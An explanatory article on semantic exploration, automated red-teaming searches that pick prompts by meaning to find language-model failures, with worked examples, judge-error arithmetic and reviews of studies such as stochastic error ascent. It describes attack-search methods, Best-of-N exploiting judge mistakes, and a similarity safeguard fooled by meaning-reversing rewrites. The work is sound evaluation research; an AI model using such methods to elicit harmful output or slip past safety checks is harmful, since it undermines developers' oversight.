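# Semantic exploration as a search method for failures in language models

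## Language model failures and the space of prompts

Semantic exploration is a family of automated methods for finding inputs that make a large language model behave wrongly. A large language model is a program that takes one text (the prompt) and produces another (the response). Its developers want to know, preferably before release, which prompts lead to false answers, offensive replies, leaked private data or other unwanted output. Semantic exploration tests prompts in sequence and chooses each new one by its meaning. The new prompt may be close in meaning to one that has already caused a failure, far from everything tried so far, or within a described kind of request. Deliberately provoking a model to find its faults is called red teaming, and semantic exploration is one way to automate it.

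Finding failures requires a search because there are too many possible prompts to test them all. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100,000 tokens is a reasonable round figure for a vocabulary. A prompt of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, can then take $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ forms. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than $10^{27}$ of them. Most of these strings are gibberish that no user would type, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly stand at each position, $10^{20}$ sentences would remain, and real prompts are often much longer. *SECA* (2025), which presents a search for rewordings that lead models into false statements, describes the space as "discrete and exponentially large". In a discrete space there is no halfway point between two words, so a search can't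 move smoothly from one prompt to the next.

Search budgets, by contrast, are in the thousands. The search in *Manifold of Failure* (2026) ran for 15,000 iterations, and Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) capped their set of test prompts at 1,000 in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

A fixed test set, written in advance, catches common failures fairly well but tends to miss rare ones. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a set of 500 will probably contain no failures, while a service that answers a million such prompts a day will produce about a thousand. Fixed sets also become less useful over time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROBELLM* that a model's errors shift as developers update it, while the test prompts stay the same.

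### Terms

The *target model* is the language model being tested, and the *prompt space* is the set of all texts that a tester could give it. A *failure* is a prompt together with a response that a stated test marks as wrong or unwanted. The *judge* applies that test and can be a program, another model or a person. A judge that looks for phone numbers in a response can be a few lines of pattern-matching code. Deciding whether a response is offensive takes a trained classifier or a human reader, and the two will not always agree.

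A *failure mode* is a group of failures that share a cause or pattern. Huang and colleagues insist that the pattern should reflect how the model fails, not merely what the prompt is about. For example, if a model gives wrong answers about drug doses, some errors might come from confusing milligrams with micrograms and others from outdated guidelines. These are two failure modes within one topic, and the model may well confuse units in chemistry questions too.

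The *failure rate* is the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution produces a failure. The distribution matters because the same model can fail rarely on ordinary questions and often on hostile ones. Most models also generate text partly at random, so a prompt can pass five times and fail on the sixth. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to predict which prompts that passed a few runs would fail if the tester repeated them more often. Each repeat counts toward the *query budget*, which is the number of times the search may call the target model.

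The tester's level of access also matters. A tester with *black-box* access sees only the target model's outputs, while one with *white-box* access also sees its weights (the numbers inside the model) and its gradients (how its output would change with small changes to the weights or the input).

### Choosing prompts by meaning

A program that picks prompts by meaning needs some way to measure it. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate trained model produces these lists, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Three are enough to show the calculation:

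- "How do I reset my password?" has the embedding $a = (1, 2, 2)$.
- "I can't log in any more, what now?" has the embedding $b = (2, 1, 2)$.
- "Why is the sea salty?" has the embedding $c = (2, 2, -3)$.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions in which two lists point. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} = \frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2}{3 \cdot 3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

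The maximum similarity is 1, for lists that point the same way. For the password question and the sea question, the sum is $2 + 4 - 6 = 0$, so their similarity is 0. The measure puts the two login questions close together even though they share hardly any words, a similarity that a comparison of spelling would miss. Wei and colleagues also use the measure inside a judge, comparing the embedding of each response with those of known bad patterns.

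Semantic exploration is a loop. The search sends starting prompts to the target model, and the judge marks the responses. For each prompt, the search records a position, which may be an embedding, a set of *descriptors* (measured properties such as topic or directness) or a *category* (a plain-language description of a set of prompts). It uses that record to choose or write the next prompt, and repeats the process until the query budget runs out. Staying close to known failures conflicts with moving away from everything already tried, so a search that does both has to split its budget between them.

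*Random search* draws every prompt from the same distribution, regardless of earlier results. *Gradient-based search* uses the target model's derivatives to decide how to change a prompt's tokens, so it needs white-box access. *Semantic exploration* needs only black-box access because its embeddings come from a different model.

### Origins in software testing

Engineers met the same difficulty in ordinary programs decades earlier. *Search-based Software Test Data Generation* (McMinn, 2004) illustrates it with a small program that takes three side lengths and classifies the triangle. One branch of the code runs only when all three sides are equal. With whole-number sides between 1 and 100, random inputs reach that branch once in 10,000 tries on average, so even extensive random testing could miss a fault there.

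Cohen (2019), in *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, traces the idea of using a distance measure to guide the search for test inputs to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976. They replaced a yes-or-no condition with a number that measures how close the input comes to meeting it. For the condition "a equals b", that number can be the absolute difference between a and b. A search can then adjust the inputs step by step and keep the changes that reduce the number, whereas random testing draws new inputs each time. Nobody can write down such a distance in advance for "the chatbot insults the user", so searches over prompts use either a score from the judge or closeness in meaning to an earlier failure as a substitute.

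McMinn also explains why the representation of the inputs matters. In standard binary code, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. The numbers are adjacent, but a search that flips one digit at a time has to change all four digits to get from one to the other. A good encoding keeps similar inputs close together. Embeddings are meant to do this for text, so any errors in an embedding also affect a search that relies on it.

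Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test prompts for another. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also generated the 500,000 test questions from a one-line instruction. A smaller classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive. The method needed only black-box access.

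That first pass was random search. The team then fed its results back in. In one variant, they put earlier questions into the generator's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn replies the classifier scored as offensive. The share of offensive replies went up, and the questions stayed about as varied as before. This is close to semantic exploration, but it imitates examples instead of using an embedding. In another variant, they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for offensive replies so that it became more likely to produce the questions behind them. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of replies counted as offensive, up from 3.7% in the random search. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, so most of the increase came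 from one idea. The chatbot and classifier were the same throughout, so the measured failure rate depended on how the questions were generated.

### A toy example

An invented example makes it easier to compare methods. In a pool of 100,000 prompts, exactly 100 fail. The failures form 5 clusters of 20, and each cluster lies in a neighbourhood of 50 prompts with similar meaning, so 40% of the prompts in each neighbourhood fail. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model always gives the same response to the same prompt.

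A prompt drawn at random from the pool has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, compared with 40% for one drawn from any of the five neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods together hold only 250 prompts, or 0.25% of the pool, so nearly all of the difficulty is in finding one. Once a search has found a single failure, 19 of the 49 other prompts around it also fail. An embedding can identify these neighbours, but not where the other four clusters are.

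The advantage of choosing prompts by meaning depends entirely on the assumption that failures cluster. If the same 100 failures were scattered at random through the pool, the neighbours of a failure would fail at the same rate as any other prompt, about 1 in 1,000, and choosing by meaning would be no better than random sampling.

### What judge error does

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good responses. Over the whole toy pool, it flags all 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good responses, so only about 9% of its 1,099 flags are real failures.

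In general, let $r$ be the failure rate, $c$ the share of failures that the judge catches and $f$ the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real, which statisticians call the judge's precision, is

$$\frac{r\,c}{r\,c + (1-r)\,f}$$

With $r = 0.001$, $c = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, only 9.1% of the judge's flags are real, mainly because failures are rare. Inside one of the toy neighbourhoods, where $r = 0.4$, more than 98% of the same judge's flags are real.

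The effect is just as large with error rates from an actual judge. *SARSteer* (2025), a work on safeguards for models that take audio input, includes a human check of its model-based judge on 500 responses. The annotators rated 314 of them safe, and the judge had wrongly flagged 43 of these. They rated 186 unsafe, and the judge had missed 3. In that sample 81% of the judge's flags were right. With the same error rates and one failure per thousand responses, fewer than 1% would be. (That is probably too gloomy for ordinary traffic, since the judge tended to react to dangerous-sounding topics, and most everyday prompts have none.)

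Scattered false flags do limited harm to a search. In the toy example, the judge flags about 19 of the 49 neighbours of a real failure but only about one in a hundred around an isolated mistake, so a few dozen queries are enough to tell the two apart. Clustered false flags do more harm. Suppose that 300 of the 999 false flags fall in one group of 500 prompts, such as questions about medieval weapons, which the judge confuses with threats. The judge then flags 60% of the responses in that group, compared with only about 40% around the real failures. A search that goes where flags are densest will use its query budget on the medieval weapons questions and report many failures there, because it maximises the judge's score and false flags raise that score as much as real failures do.

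Sampling many responses to the same request has a similar effect. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges' verdicts with human labels to measure the judges' error in automated testing. Its researchers ran five search methods on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, against four open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. One automatic judge filtered the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other published judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

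The human labels changed the ranking of the methods. Best-of-N samples many responses to variants of a request (here up to 10,000) and keeps the one that the judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after each method's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision. This is consistent with repeated sampling giving the judge more chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. There is weaker evidence that step-by-step optimisation also exploits judges' errors, because neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently as the optimisation went on.

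The "coin flip" in the title refers to accuracy on responses that one judge had already flagged, since people labelled only those. This mostly excluded plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so accuracy over all responses would surely look better. Accuracy on the flagged responses still matters most for a search, because those are the ones it reports and builds on. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged responses were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones but gives the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also describes the number of responses as falling from the most harmless rating to the most harmful. If they are, only about 22% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful.

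An obvious remedy is to use more judges. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses a panel of three to confirm each failure, with a further judge to break ties. This helps when judges err independently, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* they often didn't. On several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Collecting several flagged responses per request before counting it as a failure worked better in that study. Some searches avoid much of the problem by testing only questions with answers that a program can check, but this leaves out most of what people mean by harm.

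Missed failures are harder to deal with than false alarms, because a person can review the flagged responses and remove the false ones, but the missed failures are not among them. Perez and colleagues considered a miss the worse error and suggested lowering the threshold for a flag, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. If a judge misses all 20 failures in one of the toy clusters, perhaps because the responses are harmful but politely worded, a search can test every prompt in that neighbourhood and still record it as safe.

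## Whether failures lie close together in meaning

The toy example put its failures into clusters by construction. For a real target model, clustering is an assumption, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. The representation places prompts with similar meanings close together.
2. The target model treats prompts with similar meanings alike.
3. A failure therefore makes failure more likely among the prompts close to it.

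The conclusion is about probability, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. It also doesn't quite follow from the two premises, because the judge marks each response as a pass or a fail, and a small change in the prompt can turn a narrow pass into a fail.

The *neighbour ratio* puts a number on the conclusion. For each failure, find the $k$ prompts closest to it and work out what share of them fail. Then average over all failures and divide by the overall rate:

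$$R_k = \frac{\text{average failure rate among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of a failure}}{\text{failure rate in the whole pool}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that closeness to a failure doesn't help predict whether a prompt will fail. In the toy example, 40% of prompts in the neighbourhoods fail, compared with 0.1% in the pool, so the ratio is 400, or 388 if we count only the 49 other prompts around each failure.

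The ratio depends on $k$. With the nearest 499 prompts instead of 49, the same 19 failures would make up only 3.8% of the neighbours, and the ratio would drop to about 38, assuming no other cluster is nearby. The ratio also can't exceed 5 in a pool where 20% of prompts fail, so a ratio of 3 would mean strong clustering there but weak clustering in the toy pool.

### Embeddings, descriptors and categories

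The ratio also depends on what counts as close. Embeddings give a distance between any two prompts without anyone deciding in advance which properties matter. But the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no readable meaning, so a tester learns that two prompts are close but not why.

With descriptors, two prompts are close if they have similar values on a list of chosen properties. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) looked for poor or biased pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion by varying a personal attribute, a profession and a place in stock sentences. Three options for each gave 27 combinations, and it is easy to see which of them did badly. A search over those combinations can't find problems with a property that wasn't on the list, such as the number of people in the picture.

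When prompts are grouped by category, a failure's neighbours are the other prompts that fit the same description, and the neighbour ratio is the category's failure rate divided by the overall rate. A category can span several topics. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) collected pairs of sentences that CLIP, a text encoder behind many image generators, embedded almost identically but a second embedding model rated as different. GPT-4 described 14 patterns in these pairs, including ignored negations and ignored quantifiers ("a few books" and "many books"). It then wrote new pairs from the descriptions, and five image generators made errors on 80% of them, compared with 20.5% for a baseline.

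Language models also have high failure rates on some categories of input. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) grouped test questions by labels that came with the datasets and found sizeable groups that models often got wrong. Without such labels, a person or program must first come up with the right description of a group.

### When the embedding groups by topic

Consider a model that overlooks the word "not", and two questions about rivers:

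- "Which of these rivers flow through Germany?"
- "Which of these rivers do not flow through Germany?"

The model answers the first question correctly but gets the second wrong. An embedding will typically place the two very close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. It will place the second far from "Which of these metals are not magnetic?", even though the model gets both wrong for the same reason.

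Failures that share a single cause can still look scattered if the embedding doesn't capture that cause. Suppose that one question in twenty contains "not", whatever the topic, and that the model fails on all of these and no others. If the embedding sorts questions purely by topic, about 5% of the questions around any failure also fail, the same as in the whole pool, so the neighbour ratio is 1. Among questions that contain "not", the failure rate is 100%, so the ratio is 20.

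Real embeddings can give texts a high similarity even when their meanings differ. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about research funding that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. After one of them was negated, the similarity was 0.98. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safeguard meant to detect rewrites that change the meaning of an instruction. One rewrite turned an order to withhold a study drug from certain patients into an order to administer it. The two versions had a similarity of 0.9608, and the safeguard flagged only rewrites with a similarity below 0.60. It detected none of the 56 changes in meaning that Frias tried.

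Frias's explanation is that cosine similarity largely tracks shared wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words. In his examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full paraphrases about 6%, so the reversals nearly always scored as closer. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording, the paraphrase scored as closer 79% to 90% of the time in the two best of nine embedding set-ups. The set-up in the audited product did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition, but they suggest that a better embedding can detect a negation if differences in wording don't obscure it, which in ordinary text they often will.

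Swapping two names causes a similar problem. "Anna lent Boris ten pounds" and "Boris lent Anna ten pounds" contain the same words but have different debtors. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared sentence representations inside four language models. Pairs of sentences with the same grammar but different roles had more similar representations than pairs with the same grammar and roles but near-synonyms swapped in. Human raters gave roles more weight than grammar when judging similarity.

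Because of these errors, a semantic search near a known failure uses queries on prompts that look similar but lack its cause. Away from known failures, the search may skip an untested prompt because it looks like one already tested. Frias notes that one widely used filter for duplicate documents has a default threshold of 0.95. With that threshold and the embedding from the audited safeguard, a search that had tested the "withhold" instruction would discard the "administer" version as a duplicate. Some searches embed the model's error together with the prompt, partly to avoid this problem.

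### Whether models treat similar prompts alike

A strict version of the second premise, called a Lipschitz condition, would limit how much the model's behaviour can change between inputs a given distance apart. The available evidence is about a much looser tendency, and a lot of it comes from *routing*, choosing which of several language models should answer a query.

The simplest router sends a query to the model that did best on the most similar past queries. This can work only if models perform similarly on similar queries. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that this nearest-neighbour method matched and often beat much more elaborate ones. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) similarly found that, on five benchmarks, trained routers were only slightly better than nearest neighbours at ranking models that would answer correctly above those that wouldn't, with gains of at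 most 0.006 on the paper's measure of ranking quality. But all the methods had trouble predicting whether a model would get a particular query right, which is closer to what a search for failures needs.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, examined what neighbouring queries had in common. Each of their two collections of queries combines several benchmarks, such as grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice science. Of the 100 nearest neighbours of a query, 95.5% came from the same benchmark in one collection and 97.3% in the other. Choosing the model that had done best on the query's benchmark, without using neighbours, was competitive with the more complex routers. Much of the apparent closeness in behaviour therefore reflects the kind of question being asked, such as maths. Within a benchmark and topic, neighbours were still closer in difficulty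 than randomly chosen questions, though in one collection the difference was small.

The team then removed each benchmark in turn from the past queries and routed its questions using the others. Nearest neighbours now did no better than always using the single best model. On a score that rewards correct answers and deducts for cost, nearest neighbours got 0.6615 against 0.6618 for the single best model in the first collection, and 0.7529 against 0.7575 in the second. Most neighbours came from one other benchmark that resembled the missing one in topic or format, but the models' results on those neighbours were a poor guide to which model to choose.

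Torti and colleagues ran each query partway through a small open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the model's internal state in place of the embedding. This raised the nearest-neighbour scores to 0.7007 and 0.7731. Neighbours in the new representation more often called for the same answer format, which may explain part of the gain. Because the internal state came from a separate model, a tester with only black-box access to the target could use it too.

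The routing results apply only partly to search, because routing measures which model does best, while a search looks for where one model fails. They suggest that past failures are most useful within a kind of prompt that the search has already sampled. In an unfamiliar kind, the search has to collect new results before closeness in meaning becomes much help in predicting failures.

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 hard test questions by which of 18 models got them wrong, and compared these groups with groups based on an embedding of the text. Using the text alone left 45.2% of the questions outside any group, compared with 20.3% using the models' results alone. The best combination of the two gave the text a weight of only 0.1 and left out 3%. Most of its groups contained questions from more than one benchmark, such as general-knowledge questions and programming tasks. Saban,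 who works at Patronus AI, concludes that the pattern of failures across models is a better basis for grouping the questions than their content.

Some of that advantage is built into the method, since questions grouped by their failures are bound to have similar failures. More than half of the entries in the results table were missing and were filled in with averages. Grouping by failures is also harder to use in a search, because a new prompt can't be grouped until the models have been run on it, whereas its embedding can be computed from the text alone.

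### Predicting failures that a few runs missed

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tests the clustering assumption more directly. The researchers sent two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, and collected five responses to each prompt. They aimed to predict which of the prompts with no failures in those five responses would fail at least once in a separate round of 150.

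The predictions used only the first round. The researchers divided the prompts into five parts, keeping prompts with the same underlying intent in the same part, and predicted each part from the other four. A prompt's score therefore never relied on a near-copy of itself. This test is stricter than a plain neighbour ratio, which would count near-copies as neighbours and would probably come out higher.

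Of the prompts that had passed the first round, 790 of 4,923 (16%) failed in the second for Qwen, and 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) failed for Gemma. The researchers ranked these prompts by predicted risk in several ways and looked at the top tenth of each ranking. The table shows how many times more failures each top tenth contained than a random tenth would.

| Basis of the ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
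| Random order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 35 simple text features | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Embedding | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Graph features | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| All of these features plus benchmark labels | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Share of the 20 nearest neighbours that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |

The last row is the closest to the neighbour ratio, and it supports the assumption that failures lie close together in meaning. Simply counting failures among a prompt's neighbours roughly doubled the yield. The effect is real but moderate, since the yield could have risen at most about sixfold for Qwen and tenfold for Gemma.

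How much of it is due to meaning is less clear. The simple text features are measures such as readability formulas and counts of characters, punctuation marks and listed keywords. For Qwen, adding the embedding to them raised the number of failures found in the top tenth only negligibly, from 196 to 201. For Gemma, the number rose from 24 to 40. The embedding alone found 37, but sorting the prompts by length found 35, so meaning may not account for much of the gain.

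Graph features describe a prompt's position in a network that links each prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours, including how mixed the benchmark labels around it are. On their own, they did worse than the embedding for both models. The full set of features did best for Gemma, finding four more failures than the embedding and text features, but it also included the benchmark's own labels, so the gain can't be attributed to the graph features alone. The researchers didn't test whether any of the differences between methods were due to chance, and gaps of this size easily could be.

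The judge was another language model, and its labels matched one researcher's on 80% of a sample of 200 responses. The same judge labelled both rounds, so if its mistakes cluster by topic, as in the medieval weapons example, they would make failures look more predictable from their neighbours than they are.

### Rewriting questions that the model had answered correctly

Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem, since a program can check the answer. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 399 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. They gave the model six rewrites of each question, and it got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) wrong.

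Rewrites of one question are about as close in meaning as two prompts can be, so the team's counts can be used to calculate a neighbour ratio. When one rewrite failed, about 35% of the other five rewrites of the same question also failed. Dividing that by the overall failure rate of 8.1% gives a ratio of 4.4, out of a possible 12.4. Failures therefore cluster around particular questions. Yet almost two thirds of the other rewrites passed, and 92 of the 93 questions with a failing rewrite also had a passing one.

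The team also ran a forward-looking test on 241 other questions that the model had answered correctly. They fixed a risk score in advance, used it to search for rewrites that would fail, and looked at the model's answers only after the search had ended. The score combines three quantities:

- the lead of the correct option over the strongest wrong one on the original question
- how far the rewrite moves the model's internal state at layer 52 of its 64 layers (successive stages of processing)
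- how much that displacement grows by layer 54.

A small lead and a large, growing displacement mean high risk. For each question, a language model wrote rewrites, an automatic check removed those that changed the task, and the search kept the four with the highest scores. It then generated rewrites of those four and repeated the process for three rounds, scoring 25,691 candidates in total. Of the final selection, 20.02% failed, compared with 2.49% of control rewrites with low scores. This eightfold difference is between opposite ends of the scale, and the failure rate for an average rewrite would fall somewhere in between. The earlier rewrites' failure rate of 8.1% is a rough estimate of that average, though it comes from different questions. The rate in the final selection was about two and a half times as high.

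Before looking at the answers, the researchers also checked whether the high-scoring rewrites shared a kind of change that a tester could apply to new questions. They sorted the changes into 12 groups. Some groups were tied to particular subject matter, and the others mixed synonyms, changes of grammatical voice and general restructuring. None gave a clear rule, so the search found many more failing rewrites but no new family of failures that a tester could reuse.

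The score of Hu and colleagues measures how differently the target model internally processes a question and its faithful rewrite, whereas a prompt embedding should give the two nearly the same position. Computing the score requires white-box access and the correct answer. The score's success is therefore not evidence that choosing prompts by meaning works. If anything, it indicates that the failing rewrites had something in common inside the model that a description of the text didn't capture. The team acknowledges that a different way of writing or grouping the rewrites might still have found a family.

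### Wording, chance and isolated failures

Language models can be extremely sensitive to wording, so even prompts with nearly the same meaning can produce different behaviour. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues put the answer options of rewritten reading-comprehension questions into four different orders. Of 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. Reordering the options doesn't change the question's meaning, so an embedding that represented meaning perfectly would give all four versions the same position. Some of the MMLU rewrites may have altered the task, and an AI-assisted audit rejected about half of a sample for that reason. But the rejected rewrites failed about as often as the others (7.4% versus 8.6%), so changed meaning doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures.

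Random output weakens the evidence from each query. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five runs and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the share of Qwen's responses that counted as failures was 7.50% in one round and 7.54% in the other, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt around a known failure fails 10% of the time, a search that tries 20 of them once each has a 12% chance of finding no failure and moving on.

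The number of runs per prompt also changes the neighbour ratio. Suppose prompts near a failure fail in 10% of runs, and prompts in general fail in 1%. With one run per prompt, the ratio is 10. With 50 runs per prompt, 99% of neighbours fail at least once, but so do 39% of all prompts, and the ratio falls to 2.5. Neighbour ratios from studies with different numbers of runs per prompt are therefore not directly comparable.

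Some failures may have no failing neighbours. Sagar and colleagues warn that failure regions can be scattered, and that a model may fail on one case and handle a seemingly similar one well. The average neighbour ratio can be high even when many failures are isolated. If 60 of the 100 failures in the toy pool sat in three clusters of 20 and the other 40 were isolated, the ratio would still be about 230. A search that worked outward from known failures would do very well in the clusters but would find the isolated failures only at the same rate as random search. It would help if studies reported the share of failures without a failing neighbour alongside the average.

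An apparently isolated failure may also be a mistake by the judge, which a person can check, or one unlucky response, which repeated runs would reveal. Or it may belong to a cluster that the chosen representation doesn't show, like the river question with "not" in it. Trying a second representation could reveal such a cluster, and it is the only one of these checks that could lead to more failures of the same kind.

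## Searching outward from known failures

If failures lie close together in meaning, the simplest way to find many is to find one and then test its neighbours. In the toy pool, where one prompt in 1,000 fails, random search needs about 1,000 queries on average to find the first failure. Testing the other 49 prompts in its neighbourhood then finds 19 more. This method therefore finds 20 failures in about 1,050 queries, while random search alone would need roughly 20,000.

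To find the other four clusters, the search has to go back to random queries. Each cluster takes more queries to find than the last because fewer undiscovered failures remain. The second takes about 1,250 queries, the third about 1,700, the fourth about 2,500 and the fifth about 5,000. Finding all five takes about 11,400 random queries, plus 245 for the neighbours.

Purely random search also reaches all five clusters after about 11,400 queries. By then it has found only about 11 failures, whereas the local search has found all 100. Local search therefore finds far more failures in each cluster but doesn't discover clusters any sooner. A developer looking for causes may learn as much from the first three failures in a cluster as from all 20, but one collecting examples to retrain the model will want all of them.

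The toy search is also given the exact boundary of each neighbourhood, whereas a real search would have to estimate it and would waste another 450 queries if it continued to the nearest 500 prompts. The methods below differ mainly in when they keep searching near a failure and when they move on.

### Stochastic error ascent

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used local search to find facts that a model gets wrong. Their method, stochastic error ascent, takes its questions and answers from English Wikipedia, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. The search moves from paragraph to paragraph, and a language model turns each paragraph into prompts:

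1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, and put them to the target model without showing it the paragraph.
3. Mark a paragraph as a *source* if the target model gets more than half of its questions wrong.
4. For each source, retrieve the 50 paragraphs most similar to it. Pool the results and pick 40 at random as the next batch.
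5. Remove the new sources from the collection, so that the search can't retrieve them again.
6. Drop sources that have proved unproductive, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

If $S$ is the set of current sources, $K$ the remaining paragraphs and $f$ the embedding, step 4 retrieves

$$E = \bigcup_{s \in S} \operatorname{Top}_{50}\left\{ \frac{f(s)\cdot f(p)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert \, \lVert f(p)\rVert} \; : \; p \in K \right\}$$

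The fraction is the cosine similarity between a source and a candidate paragraph. To save time, the search first compares the sources with page summaries, then only with the paragraphs on the best-matching pages. In step 6, the search averages the error rates of the paragraphs it has reached from a source, directly or through later sources, and drops the source if the average is below 50%.

The questions that models got wrong tend to be obscure, such as which venue hosted an exhibition or what year a scholar received his doctorate. Searching related topics for more failures is sensible because a model trained on little text about one minor artist was probably trained on little about others.

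An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, supports this. Song and colleagues replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones for four of the eight target models. The overall share of wrong answers then barely rose as the search went on, but it climbed with retrieval. A version that retrieved similar paragraphs but never dropped unproductive sources fell behind the full method after a few steps. Since the random version used the same question writer and Wikipedia text, the difference is good evidence that failures of factual recall cluster by topic.

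The clustering has limits, though. The team collected 4,402 paragraphs from a longer search on GPT-4o and trained small text classifiers to predict which would produce mostly wrong answers. The better classifier was right on 68% of the paragraphs it hadn't seen. All of these paragraphs came from the search, so most already resembled a known failure. Among them, a paragraph's text was apparently only modestly useful for predicting whether GPT-4o's answers would be mostly wrong.

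The starting batch also affects which errors the search finds. When the team drew the first paragraphs from all 13 categories, GPT-4o-mini's errors were concentrated in areas including history and social science. When the team drew them from Wikipedia without regard to category, the errors were mainly about baseball and transport projects, so neither result covers everything the model doesn't know.

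### How much better than other methods?

One of the two baselines, *AutoBencher* (2024), takes a topic, repeatedly retrieves related pages and builds a difficult test set from them. With equal numbers of questions, the average error rate across the target models was 0.38 for stochastic error ascent and 0.30 for AutoBencher. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest reported gap, 0.42 against 0.26. But AutoBencher used the same 2,000 questions for every model, while stochastic error ascent ran a new search for each one, so some of the gap may come from tailoring the questions to the model rather than from the retrieval rule.

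The paper's headline result is much larger. The paper reports that stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents test tasks from its own knowledge, without an outside source such as Wikipedia. This is weak evidence because the team counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery but, for their own method, counted paragraphs on which the tested model got most questions wrong.

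Suppose a model is often wrong about where minor sculptors have exhibited. A search through Wikipedia might find ten paragraphs on this topic and count ten errors, while a single invented task on it would count as one. Retrieval by similarity adds to the repetition because it finds paragraphs similar to those already counted. The claim that each error cost 599 times less has the same problem, since it also counts these repeats as separate errors.

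Both comparisons also assume that the questions are sound. Five students checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions against their source paragraphs and found every answer present and correct. This supports GPT-4o's answer key, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia was right or that each question made sense without the paragraph. *AutoBencher* cautions that automatically generated questions can produce odd or insignificant results, and that users should check them by hand.

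Another experiment raises more doubt. The team retested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly, this time supplying the relevant text. The model got only 28.6% right, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Song and colleagues conclude that it relied on its memory instead of the text. That may be part of the explanation, but such a low score could also mean that some questions were faulty or came with the wrong passage. The students' check doesn't rule this out, because it sampled from all the questions, and any faulty ones would be concentrated among those the model got wrong.

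The query budget doesn't include the cost of writing the questions, which was about $30 per target model for 20,000 questions. For six of the eight models, this was more than the cost of getting the answers.

### ProbeLLM

After its first batch, stochastic error ascent selects only paragraphs that resemble earlier failures. Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM divides its budget between two kinds of step. In a *Macro* step, it groups the questions asked so far by their embeddings and shows a language model the most central question from each group, and the model writes a question on a topic unlike any of them. In a *Micro* step, ProbeLLM writes a variant of an existing question, for example by changing a name or attribute.

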